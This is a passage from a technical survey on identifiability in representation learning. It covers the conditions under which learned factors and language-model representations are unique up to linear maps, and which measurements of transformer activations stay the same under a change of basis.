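The theorems also require that no multidimensional factor splits into independent parts. If one did, a learner could swap its parts with those of another factor without violating the condition.

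Types M and S allow overlap, but overlapping derivatives can cancel, so that the sparsest description mixes the factors. For example, if the derivatives for two factors are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), their difference is (1, 0, 0, 0, −1), which has only two non-zero entries. Type S excludes this case by definition, while the type M theorem excludes it by a separate condition that usually holds if the decoder is sufficiently nonlinear.

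Counting non-zero derivatives is impractical during training, so Matthes and colleagues tested a substitute that penalises pairs of factors for affecting the same output. They trained autoencoders on artificial data with two, three or five factors, using five seeds. When the overlap was small, a low penalty correlated with good recovery of the factors. With more overlap, training was more likely to end in a poor solution.

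We can check whether a fitted decoder's derivatives satisfy a condition, but the theorems also require the true decoder to satisfy it. Types D, M and S are also harder to apply to a language model's residual stream because they count zeros in particular observed coordinates. The residual stream has no privileged basis, and rotating it makes most of those zeros nonzero.

Rotating the observations preserves additivity (type H₂), which resembles the common assumption that activations are sums of features. But if the sum is linear, x = Wz, then WA is also an additive decoder for every invertible matrix A, so additivity can identify the factors only if their contributions are nonlinear. The theorem has a condition on second derivatives that serves a similar purpose.

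### Mixtures without class labels

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, removes the need to observe u. Wu assumes that the factors follow a mixture of Gaussians, where each component serves as an unlabelled class. The decoder is assumed to be piecewise affine, so it applies an affine map within each region of the space, as a ReLU network does. Wu calls each map a branch, and the proof matches the branches and components of two models that produce the same observations.

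1. Each branch turns each Gaussian component into another Gaussian. Where the set of contributing branches stays the same, the density of x is a sum of these Gaussians. Different Gaussian densities are linearly independent, so the two models must use the same list. This step assumes that no two combinations of branch and component give the same Gaussian.
2. Suppose that exactly one branch starts or stops contributing at some boundary. One branch of the other model must then do the same. Applying the second model's branch and undoing the first model's gives an affine map α from one set of factors to the other.
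3. If every branch has such a boundary, every branch gives a map of this kind. Any two of these maps differ by an affine map that leaves the mixture unchanged. If the identity is the only such map, they are all equal, and α relates the two decoders everywhere.

The condition in step 3 explains the name "symmetry breaking" in the paper's full title. A mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians with the same variance, centred at −1 and 1, is unchanged by reflection about 0. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 instead, reflection changes the mixture. A single Gaussian always has such symmetries, so the usual VAE prior fails the condition.

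The result so far is the linear level of ambiguity with a shift. To reach individual coordinates, Wu also requires the factors to be independent within each component, which makes the covariance matrices diagonal. The way this helps is easiest to see with two components. If A is the linear part of α, and the covariances are Σ₁ and Σ₂ in one model and Σ̂₁ and Σ̂₂ in the other, then AΣ̂ₖAᵀ = Σₖ and

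Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = A(Σ̂₂Σ̂₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

Both ratios are diagonal, and A conjugates one into the other. If the diagonal entries are all different, A must map each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis, so it is a permutation with scaling.

Two components are generally enough for the symmetry condition. With ten Gaussian factors, iVAE needs at least 21 labelled classes. Wu suggests testing the conditions on a fitted model and measuring the margin by which they hold, but notes that no training objective can supply a property the true process lacks. Smaller margins require more data. In one family of examples, the sample size needed to tell the true decoder from a competitor rose from 29 to 29,211 as the margin fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

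The theorem requires the number of factors to equal the number of observed dimensions. It therefore doesn't apply if a language model stores more features than it has dimensions, as is commonly thought, or if it stores fewer. We would also have to assume that the map from properties of text to activations is piecewise affine. A network's use of ReLU units wouldn't guarantee this, because that map is not one of the network's layers.

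### Comparing classes that share some concepts

Labels are more useful if we know that each class involves only some of the factors. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume no particular family of distributions. They call the factors concepts and use a table of which concepts vary with which class. The table can be unknown, provided the learning method favors one with few entries.

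In their example, the concepts for sharks are "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while those for turtles are "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from all the shark concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle concepts, but not from each other.

To isolate a concept, we need a class that has it and a group of classes that all lack it but together have every other concept. Suppose we add a class of sleek ocean animals that aren't predators. This class and the turtles both lack "predator" and between them have the other three concepts, so we can now isolate "predator". We still can't isolate "ocean", because every class has it. When every concept meets this condition, Zheng and colleagues prove that the concepts can be recovered up to permutation and a separate invertible function of each concept. Concepts that never vary with class,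 such as lighting, remain mixed as a group unless they affect the observations sparsely.

This needs far fewer classes than iVAE's variability condition, but the concepts must still be independent given the class. The theorem also takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, so these must vary continuously, but the experiments used binary vectors.

Over ten runs on artificial data, recovery was better when the conditions held than when they didn't. For photographs and drawings, the experimenters varied one coordinate at a time and named the visible change, such as sleeve length or heel height. These names are plausible, but without the true concepts to compare against, they don't show that another model would find the same coordinates.

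We can check a fitted table for the required pattern of classes, and according to the theory, the true table differs only in the order of its rows. Some properties of text might satisfy the pattern. For example, poems and legal contracts differ in many ways, and a third genre could share some properties with each. Other properties, such as grammaticality, probably occur in nearly every class. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example in which all dog breeds share the concepts "barks" and "furry", so comparing breeds can't separate the two.

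### When the assumed structure is wrong

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, ask what remains identifiable if one of these assumptions fails. They start from a method that divides x into three blocks, x_a, x_b and x_c, and assumes that the blocks are independent given z. In their example, x is a chest X-ray and z is the state of the patient's disease. Breathing also affects many parts of the image, so those parts remain dependent even given the disease state.

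Without this problem, the method works like the recovery of an automaton from its Hankel matrix. Suppose that z and each block take n values. For a fixed x_b, the table of P(x_a, x_b | x_c) factors as LDR, where L contains p(x_a|z), D is diagonal with entries p(x_b|z), and R contains p(z|x_c). The table without x_b is LR. If both L and R are invertible,

(LDR)(LR)⁻¹ = LDL⁻¹.

The left side contains only observable quantities. The eigenvalues on the right are the probabilities p(x_b|z), and the eigenvectors give the distribution of x_a for each value of z. If the eigenvalues differ, the decomposition determines z up to a relabelling of its values.

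Dependence between the blocks adds an error E to the observed matrix. Li and colleagues show that E moves the eigenvalues by at most κ‖E‖, where κ = ‖L‖·‖L⁻¹‖. If the observed eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.3 and the bound is 0.1, one true eigenvalue lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the true eigenvalues are distinct. Li and colleagues conclude from this that z is exactly identifiable up to an invertible map.

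That conclusion seems too strong. Separation lets us match each true value of z with one recovered value, but several models with different small errors can fit the same data and give different probabilities. The condition also requires a gap between every pair of eigenvalues. If z varies continuously, p(x_b|z) normally takes a continuous range of values with no gaps, so the exact result appears to require that z take finitely many values.

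A second theorem allows for errors in the two models. It bounds the distance between the recovered factors and an invertible function of the true ones by a quantity proportional to those errors. To recover individual coordinates, Li and colleagues return to the exact case and assume independence and sparsity as well.

Their method scored higher than several others, including iVAE, on artificial data with dependent noise. We can't measure E outside such tests, because computing it requires knowing z. E is unlikely to be small for a language model. For example, if z were the tense of a sentence and the blocks were three parts of an activation vector, the sentence's topic, language and length would still make the blocks strongly dependent.

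## Do separately trained networks agree up to a linear map?

If two language models give every next token the same probability after every text, an invertible matrix relates their final-layer representations, provided that both representations have the same width and use every dimension. This theorem needs no assumptions about what generated the data, because it only compares the two networks. But it requires exactly equal probabilities, and two models can have almost equal probabilities and completely different representations.

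### Why equal probabilities imply a linear map

A language model's final hidden layer turns a text x into a vector f(x) of M numbers. The model also stores a vector g(y), called an unembedding, for each token y. It scores the tokens by inner products and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that probabilities of this form determine f up to multiplication by a matrix. Most image classifiers and some contrastive methods also use this form. The proof adapts earlier work on nonlinear ICA and has four steps.

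1. Choose a reference token y₀. The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels from ratios: log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every x and y.
3. Choose M other tokens whose differences from the reference token are linearly independent in both models. Make these differences the columns of matrices U and U′. Then Uᵀf(x) = U′ᵀf′(x).
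4. Since U and U′ are invertible, f′(x) = T f(x) with T = (U′ᵀ)⁻¹Uᵀ. The matrix T is the same for every text.

Step 3 assumes that such tokens exist. Roeder and colleagues call this assumption the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 tokens. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width in the thousands easily has enough, but a classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if M is at most 9.

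For example, suppose there are three tokens, a, b and c, and M = 2. One model has g(a) = (0, 0), g(b) = (1, 0) and g(c) = (0, 1). A second has g′(a) = (0, 0), g′(b) = (1, 1) and g′(c) = (0, 1). If the first model represents a text as (2, 1), the tokens score 0, 2 and 1, giving probabilities of about 9%, 67% and 24%. To produce the same scores, the second model has to represent the text as (1, 1). For every text, multiplying the first model's representation by T = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] gives the second's. The first coordinate is b's score minus a's in the first model, but b's score minus c's in the second.

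The proof resembles the one for Hankel matrices. The log-ratios form a table with a row for each token and a column for each text, and this table is the product of a matrix of unembedding differences and a matrix of representations. Two full-rank factorisations of the same table differ only by an invertible matrix. Here only the network's last step must be linear, so f can be any function of the text.

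Roeder and colleagues tested the prediction with canonical correlation analysis, which finds linear maps that make two sets of vectors as correlated as possible. For networks trained on image patches, the average correlation between two runs rose with more training, more data and wider layers. They also compared four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and the correlation between models was much higher at the last layer than at three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't cover this comparison directly, because the four models have different widths and don't give the same probabilities.

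### Models of different widths

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, remove the requirements of equal width and diversity. They prove that two models with the same vocabulary give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the probabilities. If the vectors f(x) span the whole space, this part of each model's representation is the projection of f(x) onto the span of the differences g(y) − g(y₀).

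The dimension of this part is the rank of the table of log-ratios, so it is the same for all equivalent models. It corresponds to the dimension of a minimal linear system. The rest of the representation is arbitrary, like the extra coordinate that the counter's readout ignored, so there may be no matrix that maps one full representation to the other.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. One of these properties, relational linearity, is a composition operator. Let s be a text such as "Rome", q a phrase such as "is the capital of", and sq the two joined together. A model represents q linearly if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that

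f(sq) = A_q f(s) + a_q for every text s.

(Their definition also allows the equation to hold only on a chosen subspace.) If a second model has f′ = Tf, then

f′(sq) = T A_q T⁻¹ f′(s) + T a_q.

The second model therefore also represents q linearly, and its operator is a conjugate of the first model's, with the same T for every phrase. Either all equivalent models have this property or none do. If the models don't use their whole width, this holds when the relevant subspaces lie within the parts that affect the probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that any model has the property, which is a strong requirement because the equation must hold for every text s.

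Equivalent models also agree on which differences between unembeddings are parallel, but again only in the part that affects the output. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the one between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the second pair's in every text. This condition depends only on the probabilities, which are the same in equivalent models.

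Marconato and colleagues point out that plots of real models often show parallel differences anyway. Large components with no effect on the output would hide these parallel differences, so trained models apparently don't have them. The models may satisfy the diversity condition, or training may favour some of the equivalent solutions over others.

They also list reasons why trained models may not be exactly equivalent. A model of fixed width may be unable to represent the true distribution of text. Softmax never gives a probability of zero, although some sequences never occur.

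### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks usually assign similar rather than equal probabilities. The standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log p(y|x) − log p′(y|x) over the tokens y, weighted by p(y|x). It therefore gives almost no weight to tokens that have very low probability under the first model.

Suppose that for some text, one model gives b and c log-ratios of −10 and −20 relative to a, while another gives them −20 and −10. Both models assign almost all the probability to a, and the divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. But with the first set of unembeddings from the earlier example, they represent the text as (−10, −20) and (−20, −10). If the second model swaps the numbers for some texts and not for others, in general no single matrix relates the two models' representations.

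In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have arbitrarily close output distributions without their representations being linearly related. In the first model they construct, every unembedding has length ρ, and each input's representation is closest in angle to the unembedding of its most likely label. They build the second model by permuting these unembeddings and moving each cluster of representations along with its label. As ρ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the same label for each input, so the divergence between their distributions approaches zero. The representations don't change with ρ, and for a suitable permutation, the two models' representations are not linearly related.

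In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. So if each input has one correct label, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss with unrelated representations. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar problem, because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

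They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The cluster for "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. The experiment therefore shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations. It doesn't show this for networks with nearly equal probabilities, because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small. Only the construction supports that claim. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, and a wider representation would not necessarily force the clusters into a ring.

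Nielsen and colleagues obtain a positive result by defining a distance that doesn't discount unlikely labels. It rescales the log-probabilities and measures how much the difference between the models varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1, where M is the width of the representation. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for a width of 768. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply.

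The theorem also measures dissimilarity on the log-ratios Uᵀf(x), not on f(x) itself. If U is nearly singular, a small difference in the log-ratios can correspond to a large difference in f(x).

In a simpler task, classifying points in the plane by their angle, wider networks gave smaller and less variable distances between runs, with up to twenty seeds for each width from 16 to 256. Roeder and colleagues found the same trend. Exact identifiability doesn't explain why imperfectly trained networks agree, so the explanation probably involves the architecture and the optimiser.

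### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study layers that affect the output nonlinearly, which the theorems so far don't cover. Nelson and colleagues extend identifiability to these layers by limiting how much the rest of the network can distort distances.

Let f be the network up to the layer in question and g the rest, and suppose that every optimal solution computes the same overall function. For two solutions, g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)), so if g is invertible,

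f(x) = g⁻¹(g′(f′(x))).

The map g⁻¹ ∘ g′ could be any nonlinear change of coordinates. Now suppose that g and g′ change the distance between nearby points by at most a factor of 1 + L in either direction. This is a local bi-Lipschitz condition. Applying one decoder and undoing the other changes distances by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Under further conditions, a map that nearly preserves distances lies close to a rigid motion, and the two representations agree up to such a motion with error at most

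ε = c_D Δ √(2L + L²),

where c_D and Δ don't depend on the network. If L = 0, only a rigid motion remains. But the error grows quickly because of the square root. A distortion of 1% (L = 0.01) already gives a factor of 0.14, and 10% gives 0.46.

The proof requires the decoders to be smooth and invertible and the representations to fill a convex region. The lower limit on distances is the most restrictive assumption for a language model. If a layer carries information that never reaches the output, two different vectors produce the same output, so no finite L satisfies the condition. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test but argue that common regularisation methods push networks towards it.

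They could control L more directly in small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They varied how strongly the activation function shrinks negative numbers, which limits the decoder's distortion. Pairs of autoencoders with less distortion had more similar representations, as the theorem predicts.

They also compared independently trained pairs of larger models. The table gives the average remaining distance between matched vectors, as a fraction of the diameter of the space. The rigid maps here may also rescale the whole space.

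| Pair | Best reordering of coordinates | Best rigid map | Best linear map | After ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, one pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, another pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The best linear map between the language models leaves an error of 0.131, which is only slightly lower than the rigid map's error and about three times as large as the error for the masked autoencoders (which reconstruct hidden parts of their input). Nelson and colleagues still describe the language models' linear alignment as excellent. If the models' probabilities had matched exactly and the diversity condition had held, the error in the final layer would have been zero.

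The last column shows how well ICA aligns the coordinates without using the other model. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, then after applying ICA to each, they agree up to reordering and sign changes with error Kε + K′ε². K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representations and on how clearly ICA can distinguish the directions it selects. For one pair of autoencoders, ICA closed 59% of the gap between the best reordering and the best rigid map. For the language models it closed only 25%, so their individual coordinates match poorly even after ICA.

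### Agreement with each other and with the world

Fitting a straight line to curved data shows why statistical identifiability doesn't imply structural identifiability. With enough data, every fit gives the same slope, even though the process that generated the data isn't a line.

Nelson and colleagues recover the factors behind the data by assuming that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the data nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. A white square sliding across a black background roughly fits the distance condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the process no longer preserves distances exactly.

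The modularity score measures whether each coordinate depends on only one factor. On four image datasets with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised its average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE, a specialised method, scored 0.59. These are best-case results because the experimenters had access to the true factors when they chose the training settings.

They then applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect whether an experiment had disrupted a particular gene, and was tested on plates of cells it hadn't seen. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.690 after whitening, which removes correlations, and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation of the whitened coordinates gave 0.679. A rotation preserves information, so the comparison shows that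 ICA finds better coordinates for this classifier, which splits on one coordinate at a time, but not that any coordinate corresponds to a biological factor.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, attempt a structural result for language models. They assume that discrete concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, generate both the text x and the next token y, and that x tells us about y only through c. For a model that predicts perfectly and satisfies the diversity condition, they derive

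f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The vector in brackets has an entry for every combination of concept values, so twenty yes-or-no concepts give more than a million entries. A matrix A that maps this vector to a few thousand dimensions can't be invertible. The representation would still be a linear function of the log-probabilities, but we couldn't recover all of them from it.

The approximation needs three further conditions. The text and next token together must almost determine the concepts. The tokens used in the diversity condition must imply nearly the same distribution over concepts. Finally, log p(c|x, yᵢ) and log p(c|x, y₀) must differ by at most a small δ for every c. As written, this last condition seems too strong. By Bayes' rule, the difference equals

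log [p(yᵢ|c) / p(y₀|c)] − log [p(yᵢ|x) / p(y₀|x)].

The first term doesn't depend on x, so the second, a log-ratio, can vary by at most 2δ from one text to another. These log-ratios determine f(x), so as δ approaches zero, the representation would become the same for every text. Liu and colleagues say the condition applies only to concepts relevant to the text, which would avoid this problem, but their error term also sums over the other concepts.

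*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves an exact structural result for encoders that give related observations similar vectors while keeping the vectors' distribution Gaussian. It assumes that the true state z has n independent standard Gaussian coordinates and that related observations come from z and

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent standard Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Let h(z) be the encoder's output for state z, also with n coordinates. Because h(z) has fixed variance, minimising the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² is the same as maximising the correlation between h(z′) and h(z).

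We can split each coordinate of h into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts using Hermite polynomials. The part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between the two observations. With ρ = 0.9, the linear part has correlation 0.9, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore lowers the correlation, so the optimal h is a linear map, h(z) = Qz. The Gaussian constraint makes Q a rotation or reflection.

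This result still holds approximately when training is imperfect. If the output has exactly the right covariance and the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, the mean squared distance between h(z) and some Qz is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.059, summed over all n coordinates. A small excess loss therefore guarantees a small error here, but not in next-token prediction.

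The paper also proves a converse. It assumes that the coordinates of the state are independent, both observations have the same distribution, and each coordinate changes by a function of itself plus independent noise. Under these assumptions, if every optimal encoder is linear, the state must be Gaussian. Gaussian factors are the ones linear ICA can't separate, so ICA can't remove the rotation that remains where this theorem guarantees a linear representation.

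In simulations with up to 1,024 factors, the recovered states explained over 99.9% of the variation in the true states. The encoder had the right number of outputs and an architecture matched to the network that scrambled the states, conditions nobody can arrange for real data.

### What this implies about the operators inside

If the final representations of two networks are related by T, any operator that describes how changing a text changes its representation carries over from one network to the other by conjugation, as the relational operators A_q do. If the relation is only approximate, say f′(x) = T f(x) + r(x), an operator that is exact in the first network has an error in the second. For a change m with f(m(x)) = A f(x),

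f′(m(x)) − T A T⁻¹ f′(x) = r(m(x)) − T A T⁻¹ r(x).

The error can therefore be larger than r if T A T⁻¹ stretches some directions. If the residuals are as large as those between the Pythia models, an operator from one network might predict poorly in the other.

Such an operator also need not be a step in the network's computation. When a standard transformer processes q after s, its attention layers use vectors from earlier layers at the positions in s. They don't use the final vector f(s), which is used only to predict the next token. Even if f(sq) = A_q f(s) + a_q holds exactly, the equation only describes how the results of two computations are related, since the network doesn't compute f(sq) by applying A_q to f(s).

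Networks that agree in the final layer can also still differ in earlier layers. The network that adds and the one that multiplies, from the earlier example, could produce identical final vectors. Even if a matrix T_ℓ relates the two networks at every layer ℓ, that matrix may differ from layer to layer. A linear step A from layer ℓ to layer ℓ+1 in one network then corresponds to T_{ℓ+1} A T_ℓ⁻¹ in the other, so the two steps can have different eigenvalues, as can also happen when the basis varies with the position in a text.

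## What can be measured without choosing a basis?

If an unknown invertible matrix T relates the hidden vectors of two networks, we can compare the networks only through quantities that T doesn't change, such as eigenvalues. Cosines, lengths and single coordinates depend on the basis, although researchers often report them as facts about a model.

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. The matrix T = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] sends them to (2, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is about 0.71. Both vectors had length 1, but their images have lengths 2 and about 1.41, and the second vector no longer contains a zero.

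### What survives a change of basis

An operator A becomes T A T⁻¹, and several of its properties survive because the copies of T cancel.

- If Av = λv, then the new operator sends Tv to λTv. The eigenvector moves, but the eigenvalue λ stays the same.
- Since (T A T⁻¹)(T B T⁻¹) = T AB T⁻¹, operators that commute still commute. T M T⁻¹ has the same trace as M, so the trace of any product of operators survives too.
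- If A maps a subspace S into itself, the new operator maps TS into itself. Whether such an invariant subspace exists, and how many dimensions it has, therefore doesn't depend on the basis.
- The rank survives because an invertible matrix neither merges dimensions nor adds any.

Eigenvalues alone don't determine an operator. In the earlier letter counter, the operators for a and b both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but A − I has rank 1 for a and rank 0 for b.

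With several operators, we also need quantities that involve them jointly. Let A = diag(1, 0), and let B be either diag(1, 0) or diag(0, 1). Both versions of B have eigenvalues 0 and 1, but the trace of AB is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so no single change of basis T converts one pair into the other.

Directions and probes transform differently under a change of basis T, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A displacement v between two activations becomes Tv. A linear probe computes w·z, and its weights must become (T⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same reading of Tz. For example, if v and w are both (1, 0), the T above changes v to (2, 0) and w to (0.5, −0.5). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71, while w·v is still 1. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into directions consistently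 for every T is the one that sends every probe to zero. Treating a probe's weights as the direction of a feature therefore means choosing a way to measure angles.

| Measurement | Changes of basis that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues, rank, traces of products, commutation, existence of invariant subspaces | Any invertible matrix |
| Whether vectors are linearly dependent; whether a plane separates two groups of them | Any invertible matrix |
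| Cosines, ratios of lengths, order of the principal components | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| Lengths and distances | Rotations and reflections |
| Number of zeros in a vector | Reordering and rescaling the coordinates |
| Value of one coordinate | Only changes that leave that coordinate alone |

### Cosines in networks that make the same predictions

Physicists use the term gauge freedom for a choice of description that has no observable effect. Cain (2026) applies the term to hidden layers in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Cain multiplied one hidden layer of a trained image classifier by an invertible matrix and the final weights by its inverse, which left every prediction unchanged.

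In a small network for handwritten digits, this changed the cosine between two images' hidden vectors by 0.13 on average. The old and new lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours had an average Jaccard index of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten with that index share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28% or so that Cain infers. In a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, a matrix that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of the images.

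The experiment shows that a network's predictions don't determine its cosines. Cain chose the matrices, though, so it doesn't show that training produces such different versions. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, may rule out most of them. When two matrices are applied in sequence with no unused dimension between them, the pair with the smallest weights for a given product is unique up to a rotation of the middle layer, and rotations preserve cosines. But the cosines would then partly reflect the training method's bias toward small weights.

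Cain suggests whitening the vectors first, which means multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the data. The whitened vectors are the same up to a rotation or reflection whatever T we start from, so their cosines depend on the data but no longer on the basis. If the data consist of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the whitened cosine between these two vectors is 0. Adding a third data point, (1, 1), changes it to −0.5.

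### The dispute over coordinate-free interpretability

One proposal is that an interpretability method should give the same account of a network in every smooth coordinate system, including curved ones, even when each layer has its own system. This would allow far more changes of coordinates than matrices can express.

Very little can be measured without choosing a basis. Near any point, a smooth layer acts like its matrix of derivatives J, and changing coordinates separately before and after the layer, by T and T′, turns J into T′JT⁻¹. We can choose T and T′ to turn J into any matrix with the same shape and rank, so the rank is the only local property that doesn't depend on the basis. For example, if a layer with 512 dimensions compresses its input to 22, it does so in every coordinate system. Some topological properties also stay the same, such as whether the inputs that lead to a given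 output form a line or a circle. Sparsity can change, and it probably matters to how networks work, so the proposal needs to further limit which coordinate changes are allowed.

Critics reply that parts of the network and its training already favour a particular basis. Of the bases related by linear changes, ReLU favours the basis of neurons. Plain gradient descent gives equivalent results after a rotation, but Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, rescales the update to each weight separately, so it can favour the coordinate axes even where the architecture doesn't. Random starting weights are a weaker candidate, because they usually follow a Gaussian distribution that is unchanged by rotation.

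Skip connections also limit which changes of basis the weights can absorb. A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the next vector is z + m(z). If we apply T before the layer and T′ after it, the input becomes Tz and the skip term becomes T′z, which is T′T⁻¹ times the new input. A standard transformer has no weights on the skip connection to absorb T′T⁻¹, so the weights can absorb the change of basis only if T′ = T. J then becomes T J T⁻¹, so its eigenvalues don't depend on the basis.

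*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture also forces features to have linear structure. Attention heads copy information out of the residual stream through matrices, and another matrix turns the final vector into logits. Suppose that such an interface computes a feature from the hidden vector h as the number w·h. If two contexts give the same number, their hidden vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. The information the interface uses therefore lies in a subspace that depends on w but not on the context, which the paper calls an invariant subspace. Unlike the invariant subspaces above, it need not be one that an operator maps into itself.

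The proof assumes that one linear readout recovers the feature in every context, which is already most of the conclusion. It also determines only w, which transforms like a probe under a change of basis, but the paper then uses a direction in activation space. By Yao and colleagues' theorem, getting from w to a direction requires choosing how to measure angles.

Saurez and colleagues then claim that a token's own vector is proportional to the direction of its feature, so the vector for "France" can be used to find France in other texts. This can't be exactly true of every feature, because "France" also expresses "country", and one vector can't be proportional to two different directions. A weaker claim is that a class's name has a higher cosine with examples of that class than with examples of other classes. This held for between 86% and 98% of attention heads in Llama 3 8B on the four datasets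 they plot.

In another experiment, they replaced the linear readout with a small nonlinear network and trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. In runs where the numbers formed a circle in the embeddings, the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear readout can evidently use representations that a linear one can't. Linear interfaces thus help to exclude curved changes of coordinates, which no matrix can undo, but they don't favour any particular axes.

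### How much freedom a transformer's weights allow

The permitted T differs from one part of a transformer to another.

| Part of the network | Changes of basis that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotations and reflections with uniform scaling, the same at every layer |
| Queries and keys, without rotary position encoding | Any invertible matrix, separately for each head |
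| Queries and keys, with rotary position encoding | A rotation and a scaling within each of a fixed set of planes |
| Values | Any invertible matrix, separately for each head |
| Neurons with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |

In the residual stream, dividing each vector by its size restricts the possible changes of basis. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats hidden states as known up to a rotation or reflection and recommends reporting lengths and cosines, which stay the same under both. Models with LayerNorm also subtract the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

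An attention head gives a pair of tokens the score q·k, where q is one token's query and k is the other's key. If we multiply all keys by an invertible matrix M and all queries by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, every score stays the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes this symmetry and a second one, in which adding the same number to all of a token's scores doesn't change how it distributes its attention.

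Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which pairs up a head's coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. M must commute with these rotations, so in each plane it must have the form aI + bJ, as in the earlier calculation for the quarter-turn J. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) derives this reduction and a further one for models in which several heads share the same keys, since those heads can only change together.

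The freedom that remains can still change cosines a great deal. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have cosine 0. If we triple the first plane of every key and divide the first plane of every query by three, the cosine rises to 0.8 and the model behaves as before. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys or between queries can't describe the function the model computes, although cosines in the residual stream still might.

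An attention head takes a weighted sum of its value vectors, so its output weights can undo any invertible matrix applied to all of them. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate values, and notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden units. If Saurez and colleagues computed their cosines for individual heads from vectors taken before the output weights, those cosines depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

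Claims about single coordinates make sense at the neurons, up to reordering and rescaling. A privileged basis means that "neuron 17" refers to something in the network's computation, though it doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one concept.

To show that attention has no further symmetries, we need a theorem about when two attention layers compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves one by establishing a form of linear independence between heads, and derives the RoPE case from it.

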